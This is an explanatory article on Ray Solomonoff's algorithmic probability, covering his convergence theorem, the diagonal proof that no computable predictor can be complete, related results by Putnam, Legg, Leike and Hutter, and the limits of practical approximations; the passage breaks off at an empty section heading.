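# Solomonoff's argument that a complete induction system cannot be computable

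## Algorithmic probability and what Solomonoff meant by "complete"

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American researcher who worked on artificial intelligence from its beginnings and founded a mathematical theory of prediction. He studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he also attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's course on probability. In 1956 he attended the whole of the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. He introduced his main idea, algorithmic probability, in a 1960 technical report. From 1970 he worked mostly alone, as the only member of his own company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, credit him as the first inventor of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

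Solomonoff called a prediction method complete if it finds every regularity a computer program can describe. He claimed that his own method is complete and that any complete method must be incomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out, however much time and memory it has. It follows that every prediction method a computer can run must miss some regularities.

### Predicting a sequence

Solomonoff started from the problem of sequence prediction. Symbols, here always 0 or 1, arrive one at a time, and a predictor is a rule that uses the symbols seen so far to give a probability for the next one. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, gives two easy cases. After 0101010101010, a sensible predictor puts nearly all its probability on 1. If the only visible pattern is that 0 appears 70% of the time, the best it can do is give 0 a probability of 0.7 at every step. Using only 0s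 and 1s excludes little, since anything a computer can store is already a string of them.

Gács and Vitányi describe an early conversation about this problem at Dartmouth. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested that if a machine printed the data seen so far and kept going, its next output would be a reasonable guess at the continuation. The idea made no further progress at the time. One difficulty is that many machines print the same opening but continue differently, so there must be a reason to trust some more than others. Solomonoff's eventual answer was to use all of them at once and give the simpler ones more weight.

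### Universal machines and the halting problem

Solomonoff made "all of them" precise using an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), he learned it from McCarthy and Marvin Minsky in the 1950s. A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, follows a fixed, finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. For every step-by-step calculation, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. Ordinary programming languages are universal in the same sense, if we ignore limits on memory.

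This generality creates a problem because some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no program can tell correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Suppose someone had a perfect checker. One could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about that program, so it was not perfect.

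Solomonoff uses a short loop to show how hard it can be to tell whether a particular program will stop. The loop starts with a whole number above 4, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 4 or less. Starting from 7, it ends after 14 steps. When he wrote, the loop had ended for every starting number anyone had tried, but nobody knew whether it always would.

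### The definition

Solomonoff defined algorithmic probability using a universal machine, M, whose input bits are fair coin flips. He called M the reference machine. It reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, so it can never take back a symbol, and it has a separate tape for scratch work. M may print nothing, print a few symbols and then no more, or print forever. The algorithmic probability of a string x, written P_M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x.

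To calculate it, one adds up the inputs that lead to x. A minimal program for x is an input that makes M print something beginning with x, and that would fail to do so without its last bit. A coin produces any particular program of s bits with probability 2^(−s). No minimal program for x is the opening of another, so the probabilities simply add, as Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, explains:

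P_M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x

If x had just two minimal programs, of 3 and 5 bits, P_M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/32. A universal machine has infinitely many minimal programs for every x, but each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs contribute the most. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, so it gets a much higher probability than a typical string of a million coin flips, which has no program much shorter than itself. This weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

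A prediction now takes one line. Write x1 for x followed by a 1, and x0 for x followed by a 0. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is

P_M(x1) / (P_M(x0) + P_M(x1))

The denominator leaves out programs that print x and then compute forever without printing anything else. Those programs add to P_M(x) but to neither continuation, so leaving them out makes the two probabilities sum to one. Because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print again, so no program can compute P_M exactly.

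An equivalent description that many people find easier is a weighted average of the predictions of all possible models, where a model is any program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol. Each model's weight is 2^(−length of the model) times the probability it assigned to the data seen so far. Models therefore get less weight if they are long or predicted the data badly.

Suppose there are only two models, "the symbols alternate" at 10 bits and "a fair coin" at 3 bits (both lengths are made up). After the ten symbols 0101010101, the alternating model has weight 2^(−10), since it gave the data probability 1. The coin model has weight 2^(−3) × 2^(−10) = 2^(−13). The alternating model now outweighs the coin by 8 to 1, and the vote gives a next symbol of 0 a probability of about 0.94. After ten more alternating symbols, the ratio is 8,192 to 1. The alternating model started with much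 less weight because it is longer, but it overtook the coin because it predicted the data better. In the real definition, the list has to include every program, even those that hang without giving a prediction, because no program can filter them all out.

### The convergence theorem

None of this shows that the predictions are accurate. In his 2003 lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff recalls how long it took him to find a test of accuracy and then to prove that his method passed it. In the test, a source with a finite description generates a long sequence by its own probabilistic rules, and the predictor's probability is compared with the source's at each step. He found a way to prove it after a journal asked him in 1968 to review a paper by David Willis. Willis had made the system rigorous, but his accuracy result concerned only an average ratio of true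 to estimated probabilities, so individual predictions could still be far off. Solomonoff recommended publication, but the other two reviewers had already rejected the paper, and Willis published it elsewhere two years later. Solomonoff strengthened the result and published his own theorem in 1978.

Call the source μ. Its description length, k, is the number of bits in the shortest program for M that describes it. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true one, and square it. The total squared error is the sum of these squares over all the predictions made. The theorem is that, for data from μ,

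expected total squared error ≤ ½ · k · ln 2, or about 0.35k

The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence. For a source that takes 20 bits to describe, it is about 7, even after a billion predictions. On average, then, the predictor can be off by 0.5 or more at most about 28 times in total. Over a million predictions, the mean squared error is at most 0.000007, so the typical error is below 0.003. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), Solomonoff notes that the total error of conventional statistical methods, by contrast, keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. He adds that the comparison is a little uneven, because the usual statistical models have parameters with infinitely many digits, while his theorem assumes a source with a finite description.

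The proof has three steps.

The first is a comparison between P_M and the source. A fraction 2^(−k) of the coin-flip inputs to M begin with the k-bit description of μ. On those inputs, M behaves like μ and uses the remaining flips to generate symbols with μ's probabilities. So for every string x, P_M(x) is at least C times μ(x), where C is about 2^(−k). In mathematical terms, P_M dominates μ. The prediction formula leaves out programs that stop producing output, which only raises the probabilities, so the inequality still holds.

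Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that ln(μ(x)/P_M(x)) is at most k·ln 2 for every string x, however long. The average of this quantity over sequences that μ generates is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each prediction. The relative entropies of the individual predictions therefore sum to at most k·ln 2 on average.

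The last step converts the bound on relative entropy into a bound on squared error. For a choice between two symbols, the squared error is never more than half the relative entropy. If the true probability is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.7, the squared error is 0.04 and half the relative entropy is about 0.044. Halving the relative entropy bound, k·ln 2, therefore gives the theorem's bound on squared error.

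Almost all the difficulty lies in the first step, which Solomonoff did not claim as his own. The abstract of his 1978 paper, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, credits the mathematician Leonid Levin with the inequality for the raw form of P_M and derives the version for the rescaled form from Willis's work. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* reports that Peter Gács later proved the result for the raw form too, with a larger constant, and that Marcus Hutter extended it to any finite alphabet and to other measures of error.

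Solomonoff often stated the theorem slightly too strongly. In the 2003 lecture and the 2009 chapter he wrote that the error in each probability must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols seen, and elsewhere he gave as the reason that the sum of 1/n diverges. But a finite total does not require every term to be below 1/n. Suppose the squared error is 1/j² at prediction number 2^j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero at every other prediction. The total is about 1.6, well inside the bound of 7. Yet at prediction 1,048,576, which is 2^20, the squared error is 1/400, over two thousand times larger than 1/n. Gács and Vitányi add the missing condition, that the expected errors must decline smoothly. Even then, the squared error falls faster than 1/n, so the error itself need only fall faster than 1/√n. In every case the total stays bounded and the errors go to zero, with probability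 1, which is all that completeness requires.

### What "complete" covers

A predictor is complete, in Solomonoff's sense, if its errors go to zero on data from every source that a program can describe. This is unrelated to completeness in logic, which concerns what a formal system can prove. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, calls a guarantee of this type "universal reliability", meaning that whatever mechanism produces the data, the method does not do much worse than someone who knew that mechanism. He distinguishes it from universal optimality, where the comparison is with every other prediction method.

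Gács and Vitányi give a good example of how much this covers. Suppose a sequence alternates between binary digits of π and fair coin flips. The predictions of P_M approach certainty on the digits and one half on the flips. No one has to specify in advance that π is involved or which positions are random. A complete predictor will still guess about half of the flips wrong, however long it runs, but its error measured against the true probability of one half approaches zero.

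Gács and Vitányi note that there is no bound for a source whose probabilities no program can compute. Solomonoff went slightly further and said that P_M can discover some incomputable functions.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee fast learning. Solomonoff often wrote that P_M finds any regularity using a "relatively small" amount of data, which is fair if "small" means small relative to k. For a source that takes a million bits to describe, the bound is about 350,000. Since no squared error can exceed 1, the theorem puts no limit on the errors in the first 350,000 predictions. And k is usually unknown in advance. Solomonoff considers a system that has answered algebra questions until its errors are small, then makes much larger errors when it gets questions about linguistics. The theorem still holds because a source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers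 only algebra, so k is larger and the bound allows for the new errors.

The error bound also depends on the choice of M. Any universal machine gives completeness, because a program for one runs on another with a fixed translation program in front of it. Changing machines therefore adds at most the length of that translation program to k. But if the translation program is 1,000 bits long, the bound can rise by about 350, which is a lot of error for anyone with only a few hundred observations. In the 2003 lecture, Solomonoff called it a "half truth" that one universal distribution serves for all problems. He said such a distribution will work on all problems, but poorly on most.

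For a long time he thought this dependence was a serious flaw, and he looked for an objective machine that would remove the choice. He writes in the 2009 chapter that when he believed he had found one, he realised he had no use for it. Choosing M is how a statistician puts in what they know before seeing the data. If the concepts likely to matter can be expressed briefly on M, then k is small and learning is fast. He compares a physician who draws on his own experience with one who goes strictly by the book, and says he would rather be treated by the first and defend the second in court. This is a reasonable defence for someone who has relevant experience to put in, but a weaker one for two people who have none and happen to pick different machines. Their predictions will agree in the end, but after any given amount of data they can still be far apart, and completeness provides no way to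 say which of them is right.

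## Why no computable predictor can be complete

The halting problem stops anyone from calculating P_M by its formula, but this does not rule out finding the same predictions another way. Nobody can finish adding 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on term by term, yet a short argument shows that the sum is 1. In his 2009 chapter, Solomonoff separately considers whether a computable method could match P_M's predictions or make different ones that are just as reliable. He proves that none can, and his proof covers every computable predictor and does not depend on the formula.

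### The diagonal argument

The proof is a diagonal argument. For any computable predictor, it constructs a sequence that contradicts the predictor's forecast at every step. Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same kind of argument.

Given any computable predictor R, we can construct a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, R gives a probability that the next symbol is 1, based on the symbols so far. We write 1 if that probability is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

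Suppose R gives 1 a probability of 0.3 at some step. The rule then writes 1. Nothing about the sequence is random, so the true probability of a 1 at that step was 1, and R's error is 0.7. If R gives 1 a probability of 0.8, the rule writes 0 and the error is 0.8. The error is smallest when R is undecided, and even then it is 0.5. The squared error is therefore at least 1/4 at every step, which gives

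total squared error after n symbols ≥ n/4

Completeness concerns only sources that a program can describe. This sequence is one of them because R is computable, so a program can run R and print, at each step, the bit to which R gives the lower probability. The sequence therefore has a finite description length, k, and a complete predictor's errors on it must go to zero. R's errors never fall below 0.5, so R is not complete. The same argument applies to any computable predictor, so none can be complete.

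The convergence theorem bounds P_M's total squared error on the same sequence below about 0.35k. If k is 1,000 bits, that limit is about 347, which R's total exceeds by symbol 1,387. R's total keeps growing in proportion to the length of the sequence.

Random data can also defeat R. In the appendix to his 2010 paper, Solomonoff notes that for any chosen amount up to 0.5, a similar construction gives random sources on which R's probabilities are always wrong by at least that amount. To produce an error of 0.2, a source can set the true probability of a 1 at each step 0.2 above R's probability if R's is below 0.5, and 0.2 below it otherwise. The resulting data can look like ordinary noisy measurements, yet R's total squared error grows by 0.04 with every symbol.

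One step in the proof needs a repair, because the rule tests whether a probability is below 0.5 and a program cannot always determine that. In the standard definition, which Sterkenburg gives in *Universal Prediction*, a number is computable if a program can approximate it to any desired accuracy. If R's probability is exactly 0.5, such a program may return 0.4999, then 0.499999, and so on. A second program that checks these approximations until they show which side of 0.5 the number lies on would run forever.

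The remedy is to choose a small tolerance, ε, compute an estimate within ε of R's probability, and apply the rule to the estimate. If the estimate is below 0.5, R's actual probability is below 0.5 + ε, so writing a 1 gives an error of more than 0.5 − ε. The other case works the same way. The total squared error is then at least n(½ − ε)², which for ε = 0.01 is 0.24n instead of 0.25n. The computer scientist Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), uses the same method against predictors that guess at random. The sequence-writing program estimates how likely each guess is and writes the less likely symbol, so the predictor does essentially no better than chance.

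### Laplace's rule, step by step

Laplace's rule is one of the simplest predictors. After n symbols, it assigns a probability of (ones + 1)/(n + 2) to the next symbol being a 1, where "ones" is the number of 1s so far. The diagonal argument, applied to this rule, produces the following sequence.

| Symbol | Probability of a 1 | Symbol written | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 |
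| 2nd | 1/3 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 4th | 2/5 | 1 | 0.360 |
| 5th | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 6th | 3/7 | 1 | 0.327 |
| 7th | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 8th | 4/9 | 1 | 0.309 |
| 9th | 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 10th | 5/11 | 1 | 0.298 |

Laplace's rule cannot learn the sequence 0101010101..., one of Solomonoff's easy examples, because it only counts symbols and ignores their order. Its total squared error is about 2.99 after ten symbols and about 250,000 after a million. If the alternating pattern takes 10 bits to describe, the limit for P_M is about 3.5 however long the sequence gets, and Laplace's rule exceeds that at the twelfth symbol.

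Patching the rule to predict alternation still leaves a sequence that defeats it. Suppose the patched rule gives a probability of 0.9 to the alternation continuing whenever the data have alternated from the start for at least four symbols. The diagonal argument now produces 0101100101..., which breaks the pattern at the fifth symbol, where the patch first applies. The patch no longer applies after that break, and the sequence goes back to alternating from the seventh symbol. A better patch would predict this sequence too, but another sequence would defeat it.

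Legg points out that every computable sequence has at least one computable predictor that is always right, because a predictor can run the program for that sequence and output the next symbol. But no single computable predictor eventually succeeds on all computable sequences.

The same construction also defines a sequence on which P_M is always wrong by at least 0.5. No program can print that sequence, because the convergence theorem would then require P_M's errors on it to go to zero. A program that computed P_M's predictions could print the sequence, so the predictions are incomputable. This second proof is stronger than the argument from the difficulty with the formula, because it rules out every way of calculating the predictions.

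### Putnam, Carnap and Solomonoff's own statements

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap, Solomonoff's former teacher. Carnap wanted an inductive logic, a set of rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Carnap said that a machine could in many cases work out the probability of a given prediction from given observations, though he did not think a machine could invent scientific theories.

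Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal method, which Putnam said should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He then proved that no method can meet both conditions. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) notes that Putnam's original proof, which drew on Gödel's, was fairly complicated, and replaces it with essentially the short argument above. The mathematical result holds regardless of Carnap's aims, but how badly it damages his programme depends on whether he really needed a universal method.

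Solomonoff's first long paper on induction, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), came out a year later. It proposed several models of prediction, though Solomonoff warns in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". One model was a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of all computable sources. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff remarked in the paper that this mixture is not computable. The diagonal argument shows that it can't be, because the mixture learns every computable source, and if it were computable it would also learn the sequence constructed to defeat it, which is a contradiction. The obstacle is that no program can list all the computable sources and nothing else. If one could, another program could compute the mixture to any accuracy by working down the list and adding up predictions with ever smaller weights.

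The 1964 remark is about one particular method. The general claim appears in Solomonoff's later papers, though not in the abstract of the 1978 paper with the convergence theorem. In 1986 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability must be incomputable because it is complete, and that "conversely, any computable probability measure cannot be complete". In a 1997 abstract, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he wrote that any device as accurate as algorithmic probability must be incomputable. The 2009 chapter explains the proof in words, and the 2010 paper gives it as a formal rule and adds the version with random sources.

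Statisticians reached a related result separately. Legg credits A. P. Dawid with observing in 1985 that every statistical forecasting system has sequences on which it is not calibrated. When a forecaster is calibrated, events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. On a diagonal sequence, the next bit is 1 every time the predictor gives 1 a probability below 50%.

Solomonoff's "conversely" is misleading, because "every complete predictor is incomputable" and "every computable predictor is incomplete" are the same claim. The actual converse, that every incomputable predictor is complete, is false. Suppose all programs are numbered, and a predictor, after seeing n symbols, gives the next symbol a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 if program n eventually stops and 0.8 if it does not. Anyone who could compute these probabilities could solve the halting problem, so the predictor is incomputable.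 Yet on an endless string of 0s it is wrong by at least 0.8 every time. When Solomonoff writes in 2010 that incomputability is the only way to achieve completeness, he is describing a requirement that does not by itself make predictions better.

### Simple predictors miss simple sequences

Legg shows that even a good predictor misses some sequences that are not hugely complex. He works with predictors that name the next symbol outright, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. He measures the complexity of a predictor or a sequence by the length of its shortest program.

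The program for a defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a fixed set of instructions for reversing each guess. If the predictor takes 5,000 bits and the instructions take 100 (both figures are made up), then the predictor is wrong at every step of a sequence that can be described in at most 5,100 bits. Generating the sequence takes only slightly longer than running the predictor, since each new symbol requires one run of the predictor and one reversal.

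Legg uses this result to derive a lower limit on the complexity of powerful predictors. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above n. The defeating sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n. This holds even with unlimited data, time and memory. The limit applies only to learning all the sequences up to a given complexity, and a simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complex its opening.

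That limit is nearly exact, because for every n some predictor of only slightly more than n bits does learn all of them. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so writing h into the predictor takes only slightly more than n bits. To make a prediction, the predictor runs all these programs side by side until h of them have printed far enough, then follows one whose output matches the data. Because h is built in, the predictor need not wait for programs that will never print enough. After enough symbols, only the h endless programs are left, and the data rule out those that print a different sequence. These predictors exist, but there is no general procedure for building them, because the halting problem is undecidable and so no program can find h for every n.

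A single sequence can also defeat every predictor below a given size. Legg combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one that always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, then constructs a sequence on which this combined predictor is wrong at every step. If any of the original predictors ever stopped making mistakes, it would eventually have the fewest, and the combined predictor would follow it and stop making mistakes too. So all of them keep making mistakes forever, on a sequence whose complexity is only a little over n.

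Legg's last theorem states that for any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express claims about what programs can learn, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed, a program could search through all possible proofs for one of them and print the predictor it finds. The search program would be short, since it needs only the axioms, some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the axioms prove only truths, the printed predictor would learn every sequence of complexity up to n. But any such predictor must itself have complexity of at least about n, so a program this short cannot print one when n is large. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine.

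He concludes that researchers cannot discover very powerful predictors through mathematics, and that developing them must eventually become mainly experimental. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion. It rules out proving that a particular program meets one very broad guarantee, which covers even sequences that take an astronomical time to compute. Someone could still find such a program without being able to prove that it meets the guarantee, or could prove a more modest guarantee for a simpler program.

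### Predictors that are complete for a narrower class

A computable predictor can learn every source in a class if a program can list the class, giving for each source a program that always finishes. The predictor mixes the sources' predictions with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in the order listed. The proof of the convergence theorem still applies, with k replaced by the source's position on the list. For the twentieth source, the expected total squared error is at most about 7.

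A program can list all the sequences that repeat a fixed block of symbols forever, taking the blocks in order of length, and a mixture over that list learns every one of them. Some computable sequence still defeats the mixture. It can't be one of the repeating sequences, because the mixture learns all of those. Adding it to the list produces a new mixture, but another computable sequence, not on the longer list, defeats that one too.

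A predictor can learn a much larger class of sequences if the class is defined by a limit on computing time. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, after a certain point, always prints the nth symbol within 2^n steps. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol from the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. Any faster-growing limit that a program can compute, such as 2^(2^n), would also work. The class includes every sequence that anyone could produce in practice, but the predictor is far too slow to use. After only 20 symbols, it must run about two million programs for up to two million steps each, which could need more than four trillion steps in all. Any program that computes the sequence that defeats this predictor must exceed the time limit infinitely often,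 because otherwise the predictor would learn the sequence.

Allowing predictors that are slightly less than computable does not remove the problem. P_M(x) can be approximated from below: a program can run more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding each one's probability when it prints x. The estimates only rise, but nobody can tell how far they are from the true value. A complete predictor whose next-symbol probabilities could be approximated in this way would be a reasonable second best. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that P_M's cannot, a result he credits to Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter. The proof works for any complete predictor.

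Suppose a computable predictor were complete, meaning that its errors go to zero on every computable sequence. After a long enough run of 1s, it must give another 1 a probability above 0.5, because an endless string of 1s is computable. A program can compute rising lower bounds on this probability until it finds a run length for which the bound exceeds 0.5. It then writes that many 1s followed by a 0, and repeats the search from there forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but it repeatedly has a 0 where the predictor gave 1 a probability above 0.5, so the errors never go to zero.

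Giving predictors more than ordinary computing power moves the problem to a larger class of sequences. Suppose predictors could consult a device that correctly determines whether any given program stops. A predictor could then calculate P_M's predictions to any accuracy and so learn every ordinary computable source. But programs with the same device could print sequences that no ordinary program can, and the diagonal argument would again produce one that defeats the predictor. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens with every stronger device in the standard hierarchy.

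## What approximations keep and what they lose

Solomonoff accepted that no program can compute P_M, but he denied that this matters for prediction. In his 2003 lecture, he called incomputability "not a Bug but a Feature". By 2010 he was calling it a "Win, Win" situation, because completeness requires incomputability and, he argued, incomputability has no practical drawback. Whether he was right about the drawback depends on what happens when a computable approximation replaces P_M.

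### Solomonoff's defence

In the 2003 lecture, Solomonoff compares P_M with √2. No fraction equals √2, yet people calculated with approximations to it long before mathematicians understood the difficulty. Approximations to P_M also get arbitrarily close to the true value. Solomonoff concedes that we can tell how wrong an approximation to √2 is, but can never know a useful limit on the error for P_M. In the case of √2, the square of 1.41 is below 2 and the square of 1.42 is above it, so 1.41 is off by less than 0.01.

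If a program could produce error limits that shrank to zero, one could run it until the limit was as small as desired, so P_M would be computable. Starting at 1 and subtracting the probability of every input whose output already contradicts x gives a crude upper limit on P_M(x). This limit stays above the true value because it still includes the probability of inputs that run forever without printing anything.

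The 2010 paper adds a comparison with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. When there are too many cities to check every route, people try some routes and keep the shortest. They can tell which of two routes is better, but Solomonoff says they never know how far they are from the best. The two problems are less alike than this suggests, because an exhaustive search would eventually find the best route and stop. It is also easy to compute a lower limit on the length of the best route. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a network that connects all the cities, so no round trip can be shorter than the shortest such network, which can be found quickly.

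To compare two models of the same data, Solomonoff uses a "figure of merit":

figure of merit = length of the model in bits − log₂(probability the model gives the data)

The figure is the size of a compressed file that holds both the model and the data, since a standard coding method can store the data in about −log₂ S bits if the model gives them probability S. Smaller is better. The example below uses made-up model lengths and 1,000 symbols, of which 700 are 0s, with no other visible pattern.

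| Model | Length | −log₂ S | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 3 | 1,000 | 1,003 |
| Each symbol is 0 with probability 0.7 | 15 | 881 | 896 |
| A list of all 1,000 symbols | 1,010 | 0 | 1,010 |

The coin is too simple and the list only records the data, so the middle model is best. A model's weight in P_M is 2 raised to minus this figure. Solomonoff proposes finding a set of models with the largest total weight possible within a time limit.

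Finding models that hold most of the total weight is a sensible target for an approximation. If the models found so far hold 90% of the weight, the missing models can shift the weighted average by at most 0.1, so the combined prediction of the found models is within 0.1 of P_M's. But nobody can work out what share the found models hold without knowing the weight of the missing ones.

Solomonoff replies that users need to know how accurate their predictions will be, and rarely need to know how far the approximation is from P_M. Cross-validation can estimate that accuracy by setting aside part of the data, fitting the models to the rest, and measuring the errors on the part set aside. He adds in the 2003 lecture that if the approximation was devised before anyone saw the data, all of the data can be used to test it.

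Cross-validation can't show how much of a model's error was avoidable. Suppose the data are binary digits of π and the search has not found a program for π. The best model so far is a fair coin, and cross-validation correctly estimates that it will get about half the digits wrong. P_M's predictions on the same digits would approach certainty.

Solomonoff (1985), in *Main Points of Algorithmic Probability*, observes that nobody can put a useful limit on the error of any incomplete method, including conventional ones. A statistician who fits conventional models to the digits of π knows no more about what they have missed than someone who approximates P_M. The lack of an error limit is therefore no reason to prefer the conventional models.

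In 1997 Solomonoff named the practical version resource-bounded probability. In a summary reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he describes it as a set of approximations of increasing power and a general solution to the problem of practical induction. An abstract from 2002 defines probability, for a working system, as the estimate given by the best model one can find in the available time. Probability then depends on computing time as well as data. Two people with the same data and reference machine can assign different probabilities because one has searched for longer, and a person's probabilities can change without new evidence if they keep searching.

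In the 2003 lecture, Solomonoff says that incomputability rules out the "Final Theory" that many scientists hope will put an end to revisions, since with finite computing resources we can never be certain of having found the best theory. He found this a source of joy. He is right about certainty, because a better theory may always be among the programs still running. But scientists could find a final theory without being certain that it was final, and the revisions would then stop. Certainty about the future was already impossible, since any finite set of observations also fits theories that make different predictions. Incomputability adds a doubt about data already collected, since there is no general way to confirm that a theory is the best explanation of them.

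### Degrees of incomputability

P_M(x) is incomputable, but a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that never fall. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of such numbers, and an estimated ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of its numerator and denominator rise.

Suppose P_M(x1) is 0.002 and P_M(x0) is 0.003, so the ideal probability of a 1 is 0.4. After an hour, a program has found 0.001 of the weight for each, and its estimate is 0.5. After a day, it has found all 0.002 for x1 but still only 0.001 for x0, and its estimate is 0.67. After a week, it has found all the weight for both, and its estimate is 0.4. The second estimate used more computing and more weight than the first but was further from the ideal.

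A number is limit-computable if a program's estimates converge to it, though a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that P_M's predictions are limit-computable and no better. They compare a program for such a number to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer is close to correct if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

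The prediction formula that Solomonoff used gives probabilities for 0 and 1 that cannot both be approximated from below. The two add up to one, so a rising lower limit on one gives a falling upper limit on the other. If both could be approximated from below, a program could use these limits to compute each probability to any desired accuracy, which the diagonal argument rules out.

In the raw form of P_M the two probabilities can add up to less than one, so this shortcut fails. Sterkenburg's proof, which uses ever more runs of 1s separated by single 0s, covers that case. Leike and Hutter's original proof uses a sequence in which every second symbol copies the one before it, yet the probability P_M gives to the copies does not converge to 1. No program can print this sequence, so it does not contradict completeness. If P_M's predictions were approximable from below, one could define a source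 that follows them on the odd-numbered symbols and always copies on the even-numbered ones. P_M would dominate that source, so the probability it gives to the copies would have to converge to 1 after all.

The influence of programs that stop printing fades as predictions accumulate. In the *Abstracts* in 2008, Solomonoff gives a limit on the probability that M prints no next symbol: summed over all predictions, its expected value is at most k·ln 2, or about 0.69k. Removing these programs altogether, though, makes P_M harder to approximate. One can guess whether a program will ever stop by answering "no" until it does, which changes the answer at most once. But no rule for revising guesses about whether a program will print forever settles on the right answer in every case. Leike and Hutter show that on some reference machines, the version of P_M that keeps only programs that print forever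 isn't even limit-computable.

| Quantity | Degree | Effect of more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Computable | Reaches any accuracy on request |
| P_M(x) | Approximable from below | Estimates only rise, but the remaining gap is unknown |
| Predictions from P_M | Limit-computable | Estimates get there eventually but can get worse on the way |
| P_M(x) with only programs that print forever | Not limit-computable on some machines | No program's estimates are sure to get there |

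These results help settle a disagreement between two of Solomonoff's statements. In his 1985 notes, he wrote that we never know how much "(if at all)" an estimate has improved. In 2010 he wrote that we always know when one approximation is better than another, and by how much. The 2010 statement is true of P_M(x), because the larger of two lower limits is always closer to the true value. For predictions, which are what a user wants, the more cautious 1985 statement is right.

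### Two different limits

Let q(x, t) be a program's estimate, after t steps, of the probability that a 1 follows the string x. For a fixed x, q(x, t) approaches P_M's prediction as t grows. This convergence is the basis for Solomonoff's assurance in the 2009 chapter that, with enough time spent searching, we will eventually get as little error as possible. He adds that no computable method can give us this assurance.

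A working system has to predict each symbol before it arrives. After seeing a string x of n symbols, it must therefore stop computing at some time T(n) and output the prediction q(x, T(n)). If a program sets T(n), the whole system is computable, and the diagonal argument produces a computable sequence on which the system's error is at least 0.5 at every step.

On that same sequence, P_M's errors go to zero, so from some point on, P_M gives the correct next symbol a probability above 0.9. The system gives that symbol at most 0.5. At each of those steps, the system therefore stops while its estimate is still more than 0.4 below the value it would have reached with more time.

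If the schedule T(n) is 2^n instead of n², the system may learn the old sequence, but it will fail on a new one. The same is true of any schedule that a program can compute, so the time needed to get within 0.4 of P_M on the hardest string of length n eventually exceeds every such schedule.

Solomonoff's assurance about his approximations holds when the data stay fixed and computing time grows, but not when data keep arriving and each prediction has a deadline. Completeness is a claim about data that keep arriving. His contrast with computable methods also fails, because a machine that runs his approximations on a schedule is itself a computable method.

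Sterkenburg argues that if a computable procedure decides when to stop, the resulting predictor can't be universally reliable. If the decisions are incomputable, P_M is no longer within practical reach, which defeats the purpose of approximating it. A stopping rule such as waiting until the estimate has not changed for an hour is still a computable procedure if it always stops. If it sometimes waits forever, the system sometimes makes no prediction. People could decide when to stop, but to be sure of staying close to P_M they would have to wait longer than every computable schedule, with no way to know when they had waited long enough. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) reach the same conclusion about learning algorithms in general, that none can be both implementable and powerful enough to learn all computable data.

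### Data from cheaper sources

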